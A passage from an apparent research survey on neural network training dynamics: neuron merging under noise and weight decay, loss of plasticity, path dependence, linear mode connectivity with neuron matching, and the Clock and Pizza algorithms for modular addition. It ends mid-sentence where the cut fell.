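All neurons share $\delta$ and $x$, and the rest of a neuron's gradient depends only on its own weights. SGD therefore keeps two neurons identical once their incoming and outgoing weights match. Weight decay doesn't separate them, because it shrinks both by the same fraction. Adam also keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients. *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning* (Yang, Poggio and colleagues, 2025) proves that the neurons stay identical under Adam if these averages match too.

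Equal incoming weights don't guarantee that two neurons stay identical during training. If their outgoing weights are 1 and −1, their incoming weights get opposite gradients and the neurons move apart.

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) prove similar results under gradient flow for convolutional kernels and attention heads. They also show that two ReLU neurons with proportional weights stay proportional, and that any linear dependence among the neurons in a linear layer persists. In each case, the layer can compute only what a narrower layer could.

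### How noise and weight decay bring neurons together

When two neurons are nearly identical, the difference between their gradients is roughly proportional to the distance between them. Each random batch therefore multiplies that distance by a random factor. Suppose the factor is 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the average distance grows. But one step with each factor multiplies the distance by 0.9, so after 50 steps with each, it is about half a per cent of its starting value. The average grows because the distance becomes very large in a few runs, even though it shrinks towards zero in a typical run.

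In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) use a continuous-time approximation of SGD to derive when noise drives a weight to zero. If a weight grows at rate $\mu$ near zero and fluctuates randomly by $\zeta$ times its size, its logarithm changes at an average rate of $\mu - \zeta^2/2$. The weight collapses to zero when $\zeta^2/2$ is larger than $\mu$, even though the loss alone would push it away from zero.

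One example is the loss $(\theta^2-1)^2/4$, where runs without noise finish at one of the two minima, −1 or +1. If the noise is proportional to $\theta$ and $\zeta$ exceeds $\sqrt2$, every run instead ends at zero, the local maximum between them. The runs no longer end at different minima, but only because the noise prevents the weight from reaching either one.

Noise can remove a single neuron in the same way. For a neuron $w_2\,\sigma(w_1x)$ that learns from noisy labels, Chen and colleagues prove that the state with both weights at zero attracts nearby weights when

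$$\frac{\sigma'(0)\,\eta\,\zeta^2}{2} > \frac{\left|\sum_i x_iy_i\right|}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

where $\zeta$ is now the amplitude of the label noise. The right-hand side is the steepness of the best straight line through the origin. With $\eta = 0.1$, $\zeta = 1$ and $\sigma'(0) = 1$, a neuron whose weights come close to zero will probably stay there if the steepness is below 0.05.

Chen and colleagues looked for merged neurons in VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and in ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They replaced ReLU with GELU to avoid ReLU's extra rescaling symmetry. Several layers contained large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons, but changing the batch size had no such simple effect. Since the strength of the noise in the theory depends on the learning rate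 divided by the batch size, noise may be only part of the explanation.

They also trained networks at a learning rate of 0.1 and cut it to 0.01 at different times. Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps, but networks that stayed at the higher rate for longer had fewer independent neurons and reached higher accuracy after the cut. After such a cut, a merged state may begin to repel neurons instead of attracting them, but neurons that have come closer to it take longer to separate.

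Weight decay draws neurons together for a different reason. Let the weights of two neurons be $m+d$ and $m-d$. Swapping the neurons turns $d$ into $-d$ without changing the loss, so the gradient of the loss with respect to $d$ is zero when the neurons are identical. For small $d$, the loss changes by $\frac12 d^\top A\,d$, where $A$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to $d$, and weight decay adds $2\gamma\lVert d\rVert^2$. The merged state is stable if every eigenvalue of $A$ is above $-4\gamma$. A small difference between the neurons survives only if it lowers the loss by more than it raises the weight decay penalty.

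In the talk at the Bau Lab, Ziyin also concluded that stronger regularisation produces more identical neurons. In a four-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, many neurons in the second and third layers had collapsed onto one another. Ziyin said that this happens often with Adam, but did not know why.

### The learning rate at which merging becomes possible

Yang and colleagues' result on learning rates follows from the same swap. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be all the weights of two neurons, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ their gradients. Swapping the neurons moves the network's weights by a distance of $\sqrt2\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert$ and changes its gradient by $\sqrt2\,\lVert g_1-g_2\rVert$. If $K$ is the largest curvature of the loss, the gradient can change by at most $K$ times the distance moved, so $\lVert g_1-g_2\rVert \le K\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert$. After one step with learning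 rate $\eta$, the new weights satisfy

$$(1-\eta K)\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert \;\le\; \lVert\theta_1'-\theta_2'\rVert \;\le\; (1+\eta K)\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert$$

If $\eta$ is below $1/K$, the left side is positive for distinct neurons, so they can never merge. Above $1/K$, the bound no longer rules out merging. The right side is zero for identical neurons at every learning rate, so they never split.

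The threshold is half the learning rate at which training becomes unstable, so networks at the edge of stability are well past it. Yang and colleagues suggest that training therefore has two phases, in which the network first learns the task with the arrangement of its neurons intact and later simplifies.

To test this, they started the neurons of a two-layer network on the surface of a sphere and trained it on handwritten digits. Over ten runs, they counted the connected pieces, loops and cavities in the cloud of neurons. Small learning rates preserved these counts and large ones could change them, but the network learned the task either way. They did not test large models.

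In a layer with finitely many neurons, the theorem guarantees only that the number of distinct neurons stays the same, which is weaker than "preserves the arrangement" suggests. Distinct neurons can still become practically identical. With $\eta K = 0.01$, the bound allows the distance between two neurons to shrink by a factor of about 23,000 in 1,000 steps. At large learning rates, the theorem permits merging but does not show that neurons will merge.

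### Whether the merged state depends on the seed

Suppose training merges neurons 3 and 7 in one run and neurons 12 and 40 in another. This is harmless if the remaining neurons respond to the same properties in both runs. But if a layer has only three neurons and needs three different features, and two of the neurons start close together and merge before they specialise, the layer can never have all three features. Which one it lacks may depend on the seed. A layer of 300 neurons would have many to spare, so merging would mostly remove duplicates.

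Some evidence suggests that merging uses up spare capacity. Chen and colleagues found a large drop in the fraction of independent neurons in VGG-16 between the seventh and eighth convolutional layers, where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512.

Their analysis of linear networks also suggests that different seeds can collapse to the same state. In this analysis, a two-layer network learns from a noisy teacher on data containing several independent patterns of different strengths. The network never learns a pattern whose strength $s$ is below $\eta\zeta^2/2$. This threshold depends on the data and the training settings, so every seed should fail to learn the same weak patterns. However, the calculation assumes that the starting weights are balanced and already aligned with the patterns, which removes most of the differences between seeds.

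Zhang and colleagues study a related process that runs in the other direction. A network with small starting weights first behaves as if it had one neuron, then two, and so on, with long plateaus in between. In two-layer linear networks, the data determine the order of learning, because all the neurons learn the strongest direction first. In networks with quadratic neurons, the starting weights matter more, because one neuron grows before the others. If a different neuron grew first, that alone would change only the order of the neurons, but it would affect universality if that neuron also learned a different feature.

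The main experiments on merging do not settle whether different networks keep the same features. Chen and colleagues counted independent neurons, and Yang and colleagues measured the shape of the cloud. Two networks can match on both measures and still have kept different features.

### Networks that can no longer learn

Merged neurons may do no harm while the task stays the same, but they can make learning harder if the task changes. A network has lost plasticity when, after long training, it learns new tasks less well than a freshly initialised network of the same design. This differs from forgetting, since the network may still perform its old tasks perfectly.

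*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2026) attributes loss of plasticity to two kinds of trap. The first is cloned neurons, whose weights can differ as long as certain sums of them match. The second is frozen neurons, which receive no gradient because their output has stopped responding to the input. Weight decay can free a frozen tanh neuron by shrinking its weights until its output varies again. It does not help a ReLU neuron that is off for every input, because shrinking the weights and bias together leaves it off.

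Joudaki and colleagues trained four kinds of network on 40 successive tasks from Tiny ImageNet, each with five classes. As training accuracy fell, the share of dead or duplicated neurons rose. This is a correlation, and *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites counterexamples in which inactive neurons, the size of the weights and the number of independent directions in a representation were all unreliable indicators of whether a network could still learn.

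A more direct experiment started from a trained network and built a wider one out of exact copies of its neurons. Neither ordinary SGD nor Adam separated the copies. A single step with added noise 1 per cent as large as the gradient was enough to start separating them. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, also separated them. In vision transformers, however, the copies separated slightly and then remained close.

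Noise has opposite effects in the two sets of experiments. Batch noise affects identical neurons equally and fades as two neurons approach each other, so it can bring them together but never separate them. Noise added independently to each weight doesn't fade, and it pushes neurons apart. Predicting whether noisier training will make networks more alike therefore requires knowing the kind of noise.

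The loss can sometimes be reversed. Joudaki and colleagues trained a network on an artificial task that kept changing, using plain SGD for the first half of 5 million examples and then continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting little-used neurons. Under SGD, the representation had been losing independent directions and the error had been rising, but both trends reversed after the switch. It is still unknown whether a network restored this way can find solutions as good as those of a fresh one.

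According to *FIRE* (2026), linear networks do not lose plasticity. If so, the networks in Ziyin and Chuang's alignment proof are free of one of the main ways training can go irreversibly wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the proof to nonlinear networks. Training a linear network can still go irreversibly wrong in principle, because by Zhang and colleagues' theorem, linear neurons that become exactly dependent on one another remain so under gradient flow.

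The usual experiments may also exaggerate loss of plasticity because they switch tasks abruptly, for instance by giving every image a new random label. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, blended each task into the next and found much less loss of plasticity on four benchmarks. They suggest this is because the weights stay in one basin of the loss while the basin slowly moves. If so, two networks that start in different basins could each stay in their own, so a network could keep its ability to learn and still depend heavily on its history.

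### The influence of early data

Even a network that can still fit new data may generalise worse because of what it learned first. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) call this primacy bias in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* A network with primacy bias that trains on one task and then another does worse on the second than a network that started from random weights. One of their examples is the "critical periods" that Achille and colleagues described in 2017, which are analogous to critical periods in animals, such as that of the kittens in Ziyin's slides.

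Lyle and colleagues argue that early features persist partly because training steps become too small to replace them. If a network's output doesn't depend on the length of its weight vector $\theta$, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ has an effective learning rate of $\eta/\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, so doubling the length cuts the effective rate to a quarter. To counter this, they hold the length fixed and periodically raise the learning rate again.

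They tested it on addition modulo 117, using a small transformer trained on 20 per cent of all pairs of numbers. Almost all the networks fitted their training examples within about 1,000 steps. Raising the learning rate again could trigger grokking at any point in training, and the rates that triggered it also changed the features faster. The method also improved generalisation in image classification with a growing dataset and in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards. The increase had to be temporary because the final adjustments require small steps.

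This is good evidence for Ziyin's view that large steps erase early features, and it shows that some apparent lock-in lasts only as long as the steps stay small. It is weaker evidence for universality because the experiments measured performance, and two networks can replace their bad early features with different good ones.

### The debate over path dependence

According to the Alignment Forum essay that defines path dependence, when it is high, small changes to training alter how the final model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Features that form early survive and may remove the incentive to learn alternatives. A researcher could then inspect a half-trained model and expect its properties to last, but two laboratories following slightly different recipes might get different models. When path dependence is low, the order in which features form hardly matters, because later training replaces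 early structures with ones better suited to the data. Different laboratories would get similar models, and early inspections would be less reliable. The essay does not conclude that path dependence is high or low, and it treats variation between seeds and sensitivity to deliberate interventions as separate questions.

One reader bet that current designs have almost no path dependence, because training results replicate so well. Another replied that even if 99.9999999999999 per cent of random starts reached the same outcome, a simple intervention could still lead to a different one. Producing an outcome with a chance of one in $10^{15}$ takes about 50 bits of selection, which a brief change to the training procedure can easily provide.

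In the reply's example, a two-layer ReLU network with 500 neurons learned to separate two classes of points. A network trained with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights for only about the first 100 steps found a different boundary from one trained without the penalty. The difference lasted for at least 5,000 more steps.

The example shows that an early intervention can have a lasting effect, but it is a poor test of whether ordinary training erases such effects. The network trained on simple data with exact gradients, so there was no batch noise, and it had no weight decay or other regularisation after the intervention. The gradients also shrank as the network fitted the data, so almost nothing was left to move it between equally good solutions.

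The first reader agreed that interventions of this kind could work, but wouldn't call it path dependence if the path makes no difference across the starting points that training actually uses. This narrower meaning is the relevant one for universality between seeds, but the broader meaning matters more to someone who wants to know whether a different curriculum or an early round of fine-tuning could produce a different model.

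Another reader pointed to induction heads as evidence against path dependence. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Ms Okafor" appeared earlier in a text, the head helps the model predict "Okafor" after the next "Ms". These heads appear suddenly, at about the same point in training, across a range of model sizes and designs, though not in every design tested. Their timing seems to depend on how the model represents word positions.

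This regularity is evidence against the idea that early accidents determine everything a network learns. But copying repeated text is useful in almost any document, so we would expect induction heads to be universal even if many rarer features were not. They also aren't evidence that irreversibility causes universality, because if nearly every starting point leads to the same solution, gradient flow would reach it too.

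### Telling erasure from lock-in

One can test a network that has settled by shifting its weights, continuing training on the same data and checking whether it returns to its earlier features. The comparison has to allow for reordered neurons.

If training erases history, the network returns to where it was even after a large shift. If training has locked in one of several solutions, the network recovers from small shifts, but a shift beyond a certain size moves it to a new solution, where it stays. If the network sits in a level valley and nothing moves it along the floor, even a small shift along the valley persists.

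Very slow erasure could look like no erasure, so the test should be run at more than one learning rate. When the learning rate doubles, erasure by batch noise should take about a quarter as many steps, and erasure by weight decay about half as many. A locked-in difference should hardly change until the steps or the noise are large enough to carry the network out of its basin. Repeating Mutlu's runs with weight decay and several learning rates would show whether the gap between those pairs of networks can close.

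A researcher can separate merged neurons by adding a little independent noise to each and then continue ordinary training. If the neurons merge again, the merged state is stable under training. If they move apart and the loss falls, they had been trapped in it. To find out whether the merger made the network less universal, the researcher would still have to compare the surviving features with those of networks trained from other seeds.

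## Retraining one network with different seeds, noise and step sizes

Researchers train a network twice, changing one thing, to find out which part of training determines the result. They may start both runs from the same weights but change the order of the data, or keep the batches identical but slightly change the weights in one run. Most of these experiments compare the final weights or outputs. Only a few compare the internal representations, which is necessary to test universality.

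### Copies from a shared checkpoint

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained image classifiers for a number of steps, made two copies and finished training each copy on its own random batches. They then moved in a straight line from one copy's final weights, $\theta_A$, to the other's, $\theta_B$, and tested 30 networks along the way. If $E$ is the share of images that a network gets wrong, the height of the barrier between the copies is

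$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le 1} E\big(\alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B\big) - \tfrac12\big(E(\theta_A)+E(\theta_B)\big)$$

Two networks are linearly connected if this height is close to zero, which here meant below two percentage points. Researchers usually assume that linearly connected networks lie in the same basin of the loss.

When two copies of a network trained with different batch noise from initialisation, they ended in different basins for every network except the smallest, a LeNet trained on MNIST. For the others, error rose to the level of random guessing partway along the straight line between the two copies' weights. Copies of ResNet-20, a small image network with skip connections, ended in the same basin if they split after at least 2,000 steps on CIFAR-10, or 3 per cent of training. VGG-16 reached this point after 1.5 per cent of training. For two networks trained on ImageNet,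 it came after 20 per cent for ResNet-50 and 16 per cent for Inception-v3.

Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart. Frankle and colleagues ruled this out as the explanation for their results on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by training every pair of copies for a full-length run after the split, with the learning-rate schedule restarted. The results did not change.

Chance events in the first few per cent of training determine the basin and later ones don't, which looks like lock-in. But the experiment compares weights only through their effect on the error. ResNet-20 copies that split at 2,000 steps were still linearly connected, even though the distance between them at the end was more than half the distance the network travels in its whole training. Frankle and colleagues also counted the test images that the two copies classified differently, and for full-size networks this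 number was generally about the same whether or not the copies were connected.

Connection and agreement went together only in heavily pruned networks, those with most of their weights removed. Pruned ResNet-20 copies that split at initialisation disagreed on about 1,100 of 10,000 test images, while copies that split late enough to be connected disagreed on about 350. Better accuracy accounts for some of this drop, but not most of it.

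### One weight out of place

Batch noise disturbs both copies at every step, so it can't show how small a disturbance is enough to leave a barrier between them. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) gave both copies the same batches in the same order and made the computation deterministic, so two undisturbed copies finished identical. They then disturbed one copy once. In a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at initialisation was enough to leave a barrier at the end of training. The change was smaller than the rounding differences that ordinary hardware introduces between runs.

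This sensitivity fades quickly. The same disturbances produced much lower barriers when they came 0.5 per cent of the way through training, about 125 steps into a run of 25,000. After the halfway point, only a disturbance a tenth as large as the initial weights produced any barrier.

In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment and compared outputs as well as barriers. In VGG-16, a tiny disturbance in roughly the first 2,500 steps led to a barrier and to different predictions on test images. Later disturbances had far less effect.

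Zhou and colleagues also followed the network's tangent kernel, a table of how much a small training step on one input changes the output on another. The kernel changed rapidly at first, then kept changing within a narrow range of directions. To see whether the later changes mattered, they replaced the network partway through training with its straight-line approximation, which freezes the kernel. Test accuracy was generally higher the later they made the switch, including after step 2,000. The network therefore keeps improving in ways that lazy training would not allow, even after small disturbances have stopped mattering.

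Kwok and colleagues are among the few who compared the networks' internal representations. They computed CKA between the two copies' last block of layers on 1,000 images. Earlier and larger disturbances made the representations less similar, as did anything that raised the barrier. Even copies with no barrier between them had somewhat different representations. Averaging the two copies' outputs gave higher accuracy when their representations were less similar, so the copies had learned usefully different things.

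These runs were fairly short, and most used no weight decay. They show that SGD magnifies a chance difference from early in training and that the difference is still there 25,000 steps later, but they don't show that it would last however long training continued.

Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start and using a wider, shallower network each made training less sensitive. Combining the two lowered the barriers further but did not remove them. Large steps may therefore reduce universality early in training, by magnifying accidental differences, and increase it later, by erasing differences along the valley. The paper's main text reports that larger batches make training more stable, but its appendix reports that they raise the barriers. The two passages also contradict each other on weight decay.

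Networks that had already trained on another task were much less sensitive to small disturbances. When Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 fully on CIFAR-100 and then on CIFAR-10, disturbances of up to 1 per cent of the initial weights left no barrier between the two copies. The copies stayed in one basin but ended about the same distance apart whether the disturbance was 0.001 per cent or 0.1 per cent. More pretraining did not always reduce this sensitivity. On two language tasks, a BERT model was most sensitive when it started from the last of three checkpoints, after two million steps.

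### Matching the neurons first

The straight-line test mixes the weights of neuron 1 in one network with those of neuron 1 in the other, even if the two neurons compute different features. Suppose a network computes $f(x) = x$ with two ReLU neurons. One has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and the other has incoming and outgoing weights of −1. Swapping them gives a second network with the same function and the same features. Halfway between the two networks, every weight is zero, so the output is zero too. The resulting barrier comes entirely from the order of the neurons.

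In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the order of neurons explains essentially all the barriers between networks trained from different seeds. In the formal version, which *REPAIR* (2022) reproduces, SGD on sufficiently wide networks will, with high probability, find solutions that become linearly connected once their neurons are correctly reordered.

Finding the right order is the hard part, since the neurons in VGG-16 can be ordered in about $10^{35160}$ ways. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) tried several methods. One runs both networks on the same images and, in each layer, pairs the neurons so that their activations are as close as possible. Fast algorithms solve this exactly. Another pairs neurons by their weights, without using images. This problem is harder because reordering one layer changes which order is best for the next, so the algorithm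 improves one layer at a time until the orders stop changing. It still takes only seconds to minutes.

After matching, two wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds had no barrier between them, but ResNets of ordinary width still did. On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier by 67 per cent. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that failing to find a good order doesn't prove that none exists, because there are too many orders to check them all.

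They also constructed a pair of solutions by hand that no reordering can connect. So a network's design doesn't guarantee connectivity, and SGD must somehow favour solutions that have it. The paper doesn't establish how SGD does this. The reason might be the entropic term, but it might equally be small starting weights or the order in which networks learn patterns.

Connection after matching is better evidence of shared features than connection between two copies of one network. If the network halfway between the two works, each neuron must have been matched with one similar enough to average with. In a very wide layer, though, such a match may exist by luck. Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022), in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, trained pairs of fully connected networks from different seeds, matched their neurons by activation and then applied the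 same reordering to the starting weights. The average of the two reordered but untrained networks classified images well above chance. Part of the agreement between wide networks may therefore come from having many random neurons to choose from, just as very wide untrained layers can have a high CKA.

A barrier that remains after matching is also ambiguous, because it can appear even when the features match. Suppose one network has a channel with weights (2, 0.5) and another has (0.5, 2). Each computes $x$ with one neuron that responds to the same input, but the channel halfway between them has weights (1.25, 1.25) and computes about $1.56x$. Reordering can't fix this, because the channels differ in scale. Averaging imperfectly matched neurons also weakens the signal. If two matched neurons each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.4, their average has a variance of only 0.7. *REPAIR*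 corrects this loss by rescaling the halfway network's activations, so some of the barriers in earlier work came from the averaging and not from the features.

Most of the evidence also concerns pairs of networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weak form of the conjecture, in which any two networks can be connected by reordering neurons, from a strong form, in which each network has a single reordering that connects it to all the others. The strong form is closer to what a shared catalogue of features would require, but it has much less support. The paper does find that the same reordering can connect two networks throughout their training.

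In the butterfly experiments, Kwok and colleagues reordered the neurons of the disturbed copy to match the other copy, but the barrier stayed as high as before. They take this as a sign that the copies had learned different functions, since the same method usually lowers barriers between networks from different seeds at least a little. That seems right, especially since the copies' representations also differed, though better matching might have found a low-barrier path between them.

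### The same path through the space of predictions

Another approach is to compare only the networks' predictions and ignore their weights. In *The training process of many deep networks explores the same low-dimensional manifold*, Mao and colleagues (2024) followed 2,296 training configurations and described each network, at each stage of training, by the probabilities it assigned to every class for every image. The space of these probabilities has an enormous number of dimensions, but the runs stayed close to a common path that can be described with only a few.

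Some of this agreement is unsurprising. Untrained networks are mostly undecided between the classes and well-trained ones are mostly right, so successful runs start close together in this space and finish close together. The shared route in between is more interesting because it suggests that different networks go through similar stages, in which they classify some images correctly and not others.

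This still doesn't settle whether the networks share features. In Braun and colleagues' elephant experiment, a network's hidden layer changed drastically while its predicted class for every training image stayed the same, so the change would not appear in the space of predicted classes. A summary in a few dimensions can also hide disagreement on unusual images.

Runs can also look alike because the measurement is coarse. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained 40 networks from different seeds on each of several tasks. They summarised the weights at each checkpoint by 14 statistics, such as their norm and variance, and sorted the checkpoints into a few typical states. All 40 runs of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 passed through the same states in the same order. On modular addition, the runs took different routes, and their time to generalise varied with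 the route. Two runs on the quickest route averaged 1,810 epochs, and four on the slowest averaged 5,450.

The difference depended on the architecture as well as the task. When Hu and colleagues removed the skip connections and batch normalisation from the ResNet, its runs also began to take different routes. Whether the seed matters therefore depends partly on design choices that have little to do with noise. But networks with similar norms and variances can have different features, and two runs may reach the same solution at different times.

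### Accuracy without noise

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with full batches, which removes the sampling noise. With suitable settings and an explicit penalty on the size of the gradients, these networks reached about the same accuracy as networks trained with SGD. The similar accuracy makes it easier to compare the features of the two kinds of network.

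The penalty replaces the part of the entropic term that sampling would have supplied. Smith and colleagues similarly recovered the accuracy of large learning rates by adding such a penalty at small ones. The full-batch result also partly answers the listener's question to Ziyin at the Bau Lab, because it suggests that deep learning would still work without noise. It doesn't show whether the full-batch networks had the same features as one another.

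### Do larger steps make different seeds more alike?

In experiments that vary the learning rate or batch size, the predicted result depends on whether the two networks start from the same weights. Two copies with the same starting weights and data would finish identical under gradient flow, so adding noise can only make them differ. Two networks with different starting weights would keep some of their differences under gradient flow, but under Ziyin's hypothesis, noise and finite steps should remove them.

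Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, trained two copies of one initialisation on separate parts of a dataset. Larger batches and smaller learning rates generally made the trained models more similar. This is compatible with the hypothesis, despite appearing to contradict it, because the copies started with the same weights and training with less noise and smaller steps preserved more of what they shared. Similarity also did not reliably predict linear connectivity. Simple fully connected networks could be nearly perpendicular to each other and still linearly connected, while deep networks with high similarity had barriers between them.

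Benzing and colleagues come closer to a real test because their networks had different seeds. They compared a smaller and a larger learning rate in convolutional networks, matching the neurons in each case. The barrier was very small at the smaller rate and clearly higher at the larger one. They saw the same pattern with other datasets and designs, and with both SGD and Adam, but did not find it in fully connected networks.

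This goes against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which larger steps always make networks more alike, but it is not decisive. The effect appeared at learning rates so high that some runs failed to converge, and training in that range may scatter networks among different basins before erasure can take effect. Benzing and colleagues also measured barriers rather than features, so the networks may have differed in scale.

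By contrast, Qu and Horváth found in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) that higher learning rates and stronger weight decay make it easier to connect two networks by matching their weights. The paper links this to weight matrices of lower rank, in which a few directions account for most of a matrix's effect, so there is less to match. Because results point in both directions, we can't tell from barriers whether stronger erasure produces more universal features.

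Results on longer training are also mixed. Ainsworth and colleagues matched fully connected networks from different seeds throughout training and found that connectivity emerged only gradually. Benzing and colleagues found it already present at initialisation when they used the reordering from the end of training. So training may make the networks more alike, or it may only make the right reordering easier to find. In Mutlu's image classifiers, which started out the same but were trained differently early on, the gap in CKA grew with further training.

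Ziyin and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test for representations. In their experiment on pairs of small ReLU networks, alignment did not depend on batch size and disappeared at large weight decay. They used only one learning rate each with SGD and Adam, so they did not test the effect of step size.

*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) studies very deep or wide networks in which a long run of neighbouring layers has nearly the same representation. Networks from different seeds differ most in these blocks of layers. Cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 greatly reduced the blocks, which might make networks from different seeds more alike, but that experiment did not compare seeds. The paper did compare them for pretraining on another task and for two kinds of regularisation, all of which raised the CKA between networks.

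Changing the task can have a large effect on how similar networks from different seeds are, even if the noise stays the same. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), networks trained on the same two tasks from different seeds had a CKA of at least 0.89 with each other. Agreement between seeds rose with the number of tasks. Some representations that work for one task don't work for two, so the networks have fewer ways to differ.

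There is better evidence that ordinary training settings help a network move away from its starting weights. *The Directionality of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks* (Singh, He and colleagues, 2025) reports the cosine similarity between a ResNet-50's weights at every pair of epochs, including the start, during training on ImageNet. The average was 0.764 with momentum and weight decay, 0.931 without weight decay, and 0.979 without either, where performance was also about 8 per cent worse. An average of 1 would mean that the final weights were a rescaled copy of the random initial ones. These comparisons were within single runs, so they show that a network moved further from its start, but not that networks from different starts moved closer together.

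### An experiment that would test it

No published experiment seems to vary the learning rate, batch size and length of training across different seeds and report how similar the features are. The theory is precise enough to guide the design of such an experiment.

Suppose a researcher trains ten networks from different seeds at each setting, which gives 45 pairs to compare. There is no weight decay, because it would erase starting weights by itself. At every step, 5 per cent of the labels are replaced with random ones, so that the gradients never vanish. The amount of learning then depends roughly on the learning rate $\eta$ times the number of steps $T$. Erasure by batch noise depends roughly on $\eta^2T/B$, where $B$ is the batch size. This gives the following runs, with both amounts relative to the first:

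| Learning rate | Batch size | Steps | Learning | Erasure by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100 | 20,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 40,000 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 80,000 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 400 | 20,000 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.02 | 400 | 80,000 | 4 | 1 |

If batch noise makes features alike, the three settings with an erasure of 1 should give about the same similarity between seeds, and the other two should give less. If only the amount of learning matters, the last setting should give clearly more similarity than the others. The starting weights must be large and unbalanced enough to leave a visible trace to erase.

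Grouping images by class can by itself raise CKA, so the researcher should compare networks at equal test accuracy and also compute CKA among images of a single class. Untrained networks of the same width would provide a baseline. To test features as well as whole representations, the researcher could match neurons between networks on one set of images and measure how well the matched neurons agree on another.

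Each setting should also include pairs of networks that share their starting weights but see the data in a different order. If training has erased the effect of the starting weights, these pairs will be no more alike than pairs that differ in both starting weights and data order. Even then, the networks could all reach different solutions because of chance during training.

A final group of networks would train on full batches with very small steps and an explicit gradient penalty like the one Geiping and colleagues used, set to match the entropic term of the first setting. This training is almost reversible because it is close to gradient flow on a different loss. If these networks became as similar across seeds as the ones trained with SGD, the penalty would be the cause, and irreversible training would only be the usual way to produce it. If they stayed different while the SGD networks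 became similar, noise or large steps would be having an effect that the penalty leaves out.

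## Small tasks where the learned algorithm can be read

Experiments on retrained image networks usually produce a number, such as a barrier height or a CKA score, that can be hard to relate to how the networks work. With small tasks such as simple arithmetic, researchers can instead work out from a trained network's weights how it reaches its answers, then compare its method with another network's.

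The usual task is modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face. The network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to $p-1$ and must output the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$. Researchers often choose a prime such as 59 or 113 for $p$. With $p = 59$ there are only 3,481 possible input pairs, so they can test a network on all of them.

### Adding angles

On a twelve-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. The same sum can be done with angles, because each hour is 30 degrees. 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90, which add up to 390. That is the same direction as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock.

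A network can store an angle as two activations, its cosine and its sine, so 10 becomes (0.5, −0.87) and 3 becomes (0, 1). Two identities from school trigonometry then add the angles:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y, \qquad \sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y$$

The result is (0.87, 0.5), the position of 1. The network gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

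which is highest when $c$ is correct. With $k = 1$ on the twelve-hour clock, the answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

The frequency $k$ is the number of times the numbers go round the circle. For $p = 59$ there are 29 different frequencies, since the others are mirror images. A single frequency leaves little room for error, because the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.994. Networks therefore add up the scores from several frequencies. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found the frequencies 3, 17 and 44 in one network. Under the formula above, these three give the correct answer a score of 3 and the best wrong answer only 1.94.

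### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong and colleagues compared two kinds of small transformer on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which gives every input the same weight. Both kinds reached perfect accuracy and usually placed the numbers on circles. The transformers with ordinary attention appeared to add angles, a method the paper calls the Clock. Adding angles requires products such as $\cos x\cos y$, which ordinary attention can compute because it multiplies inputs by weights that depend on the inputs.

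The network with constant attention used a method that Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza. It averages the two points. The average of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at 15 degrees. The numbers 0 and 1 have the same sum, and their midpoint also lies at 15 degrees, only further out. The midpoint of 5 and 8, which also add up to 1, is at 195 degrees, directly across the centre. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find the line. This takes absolute values, which are easy for ReLU neurons because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The score becomes

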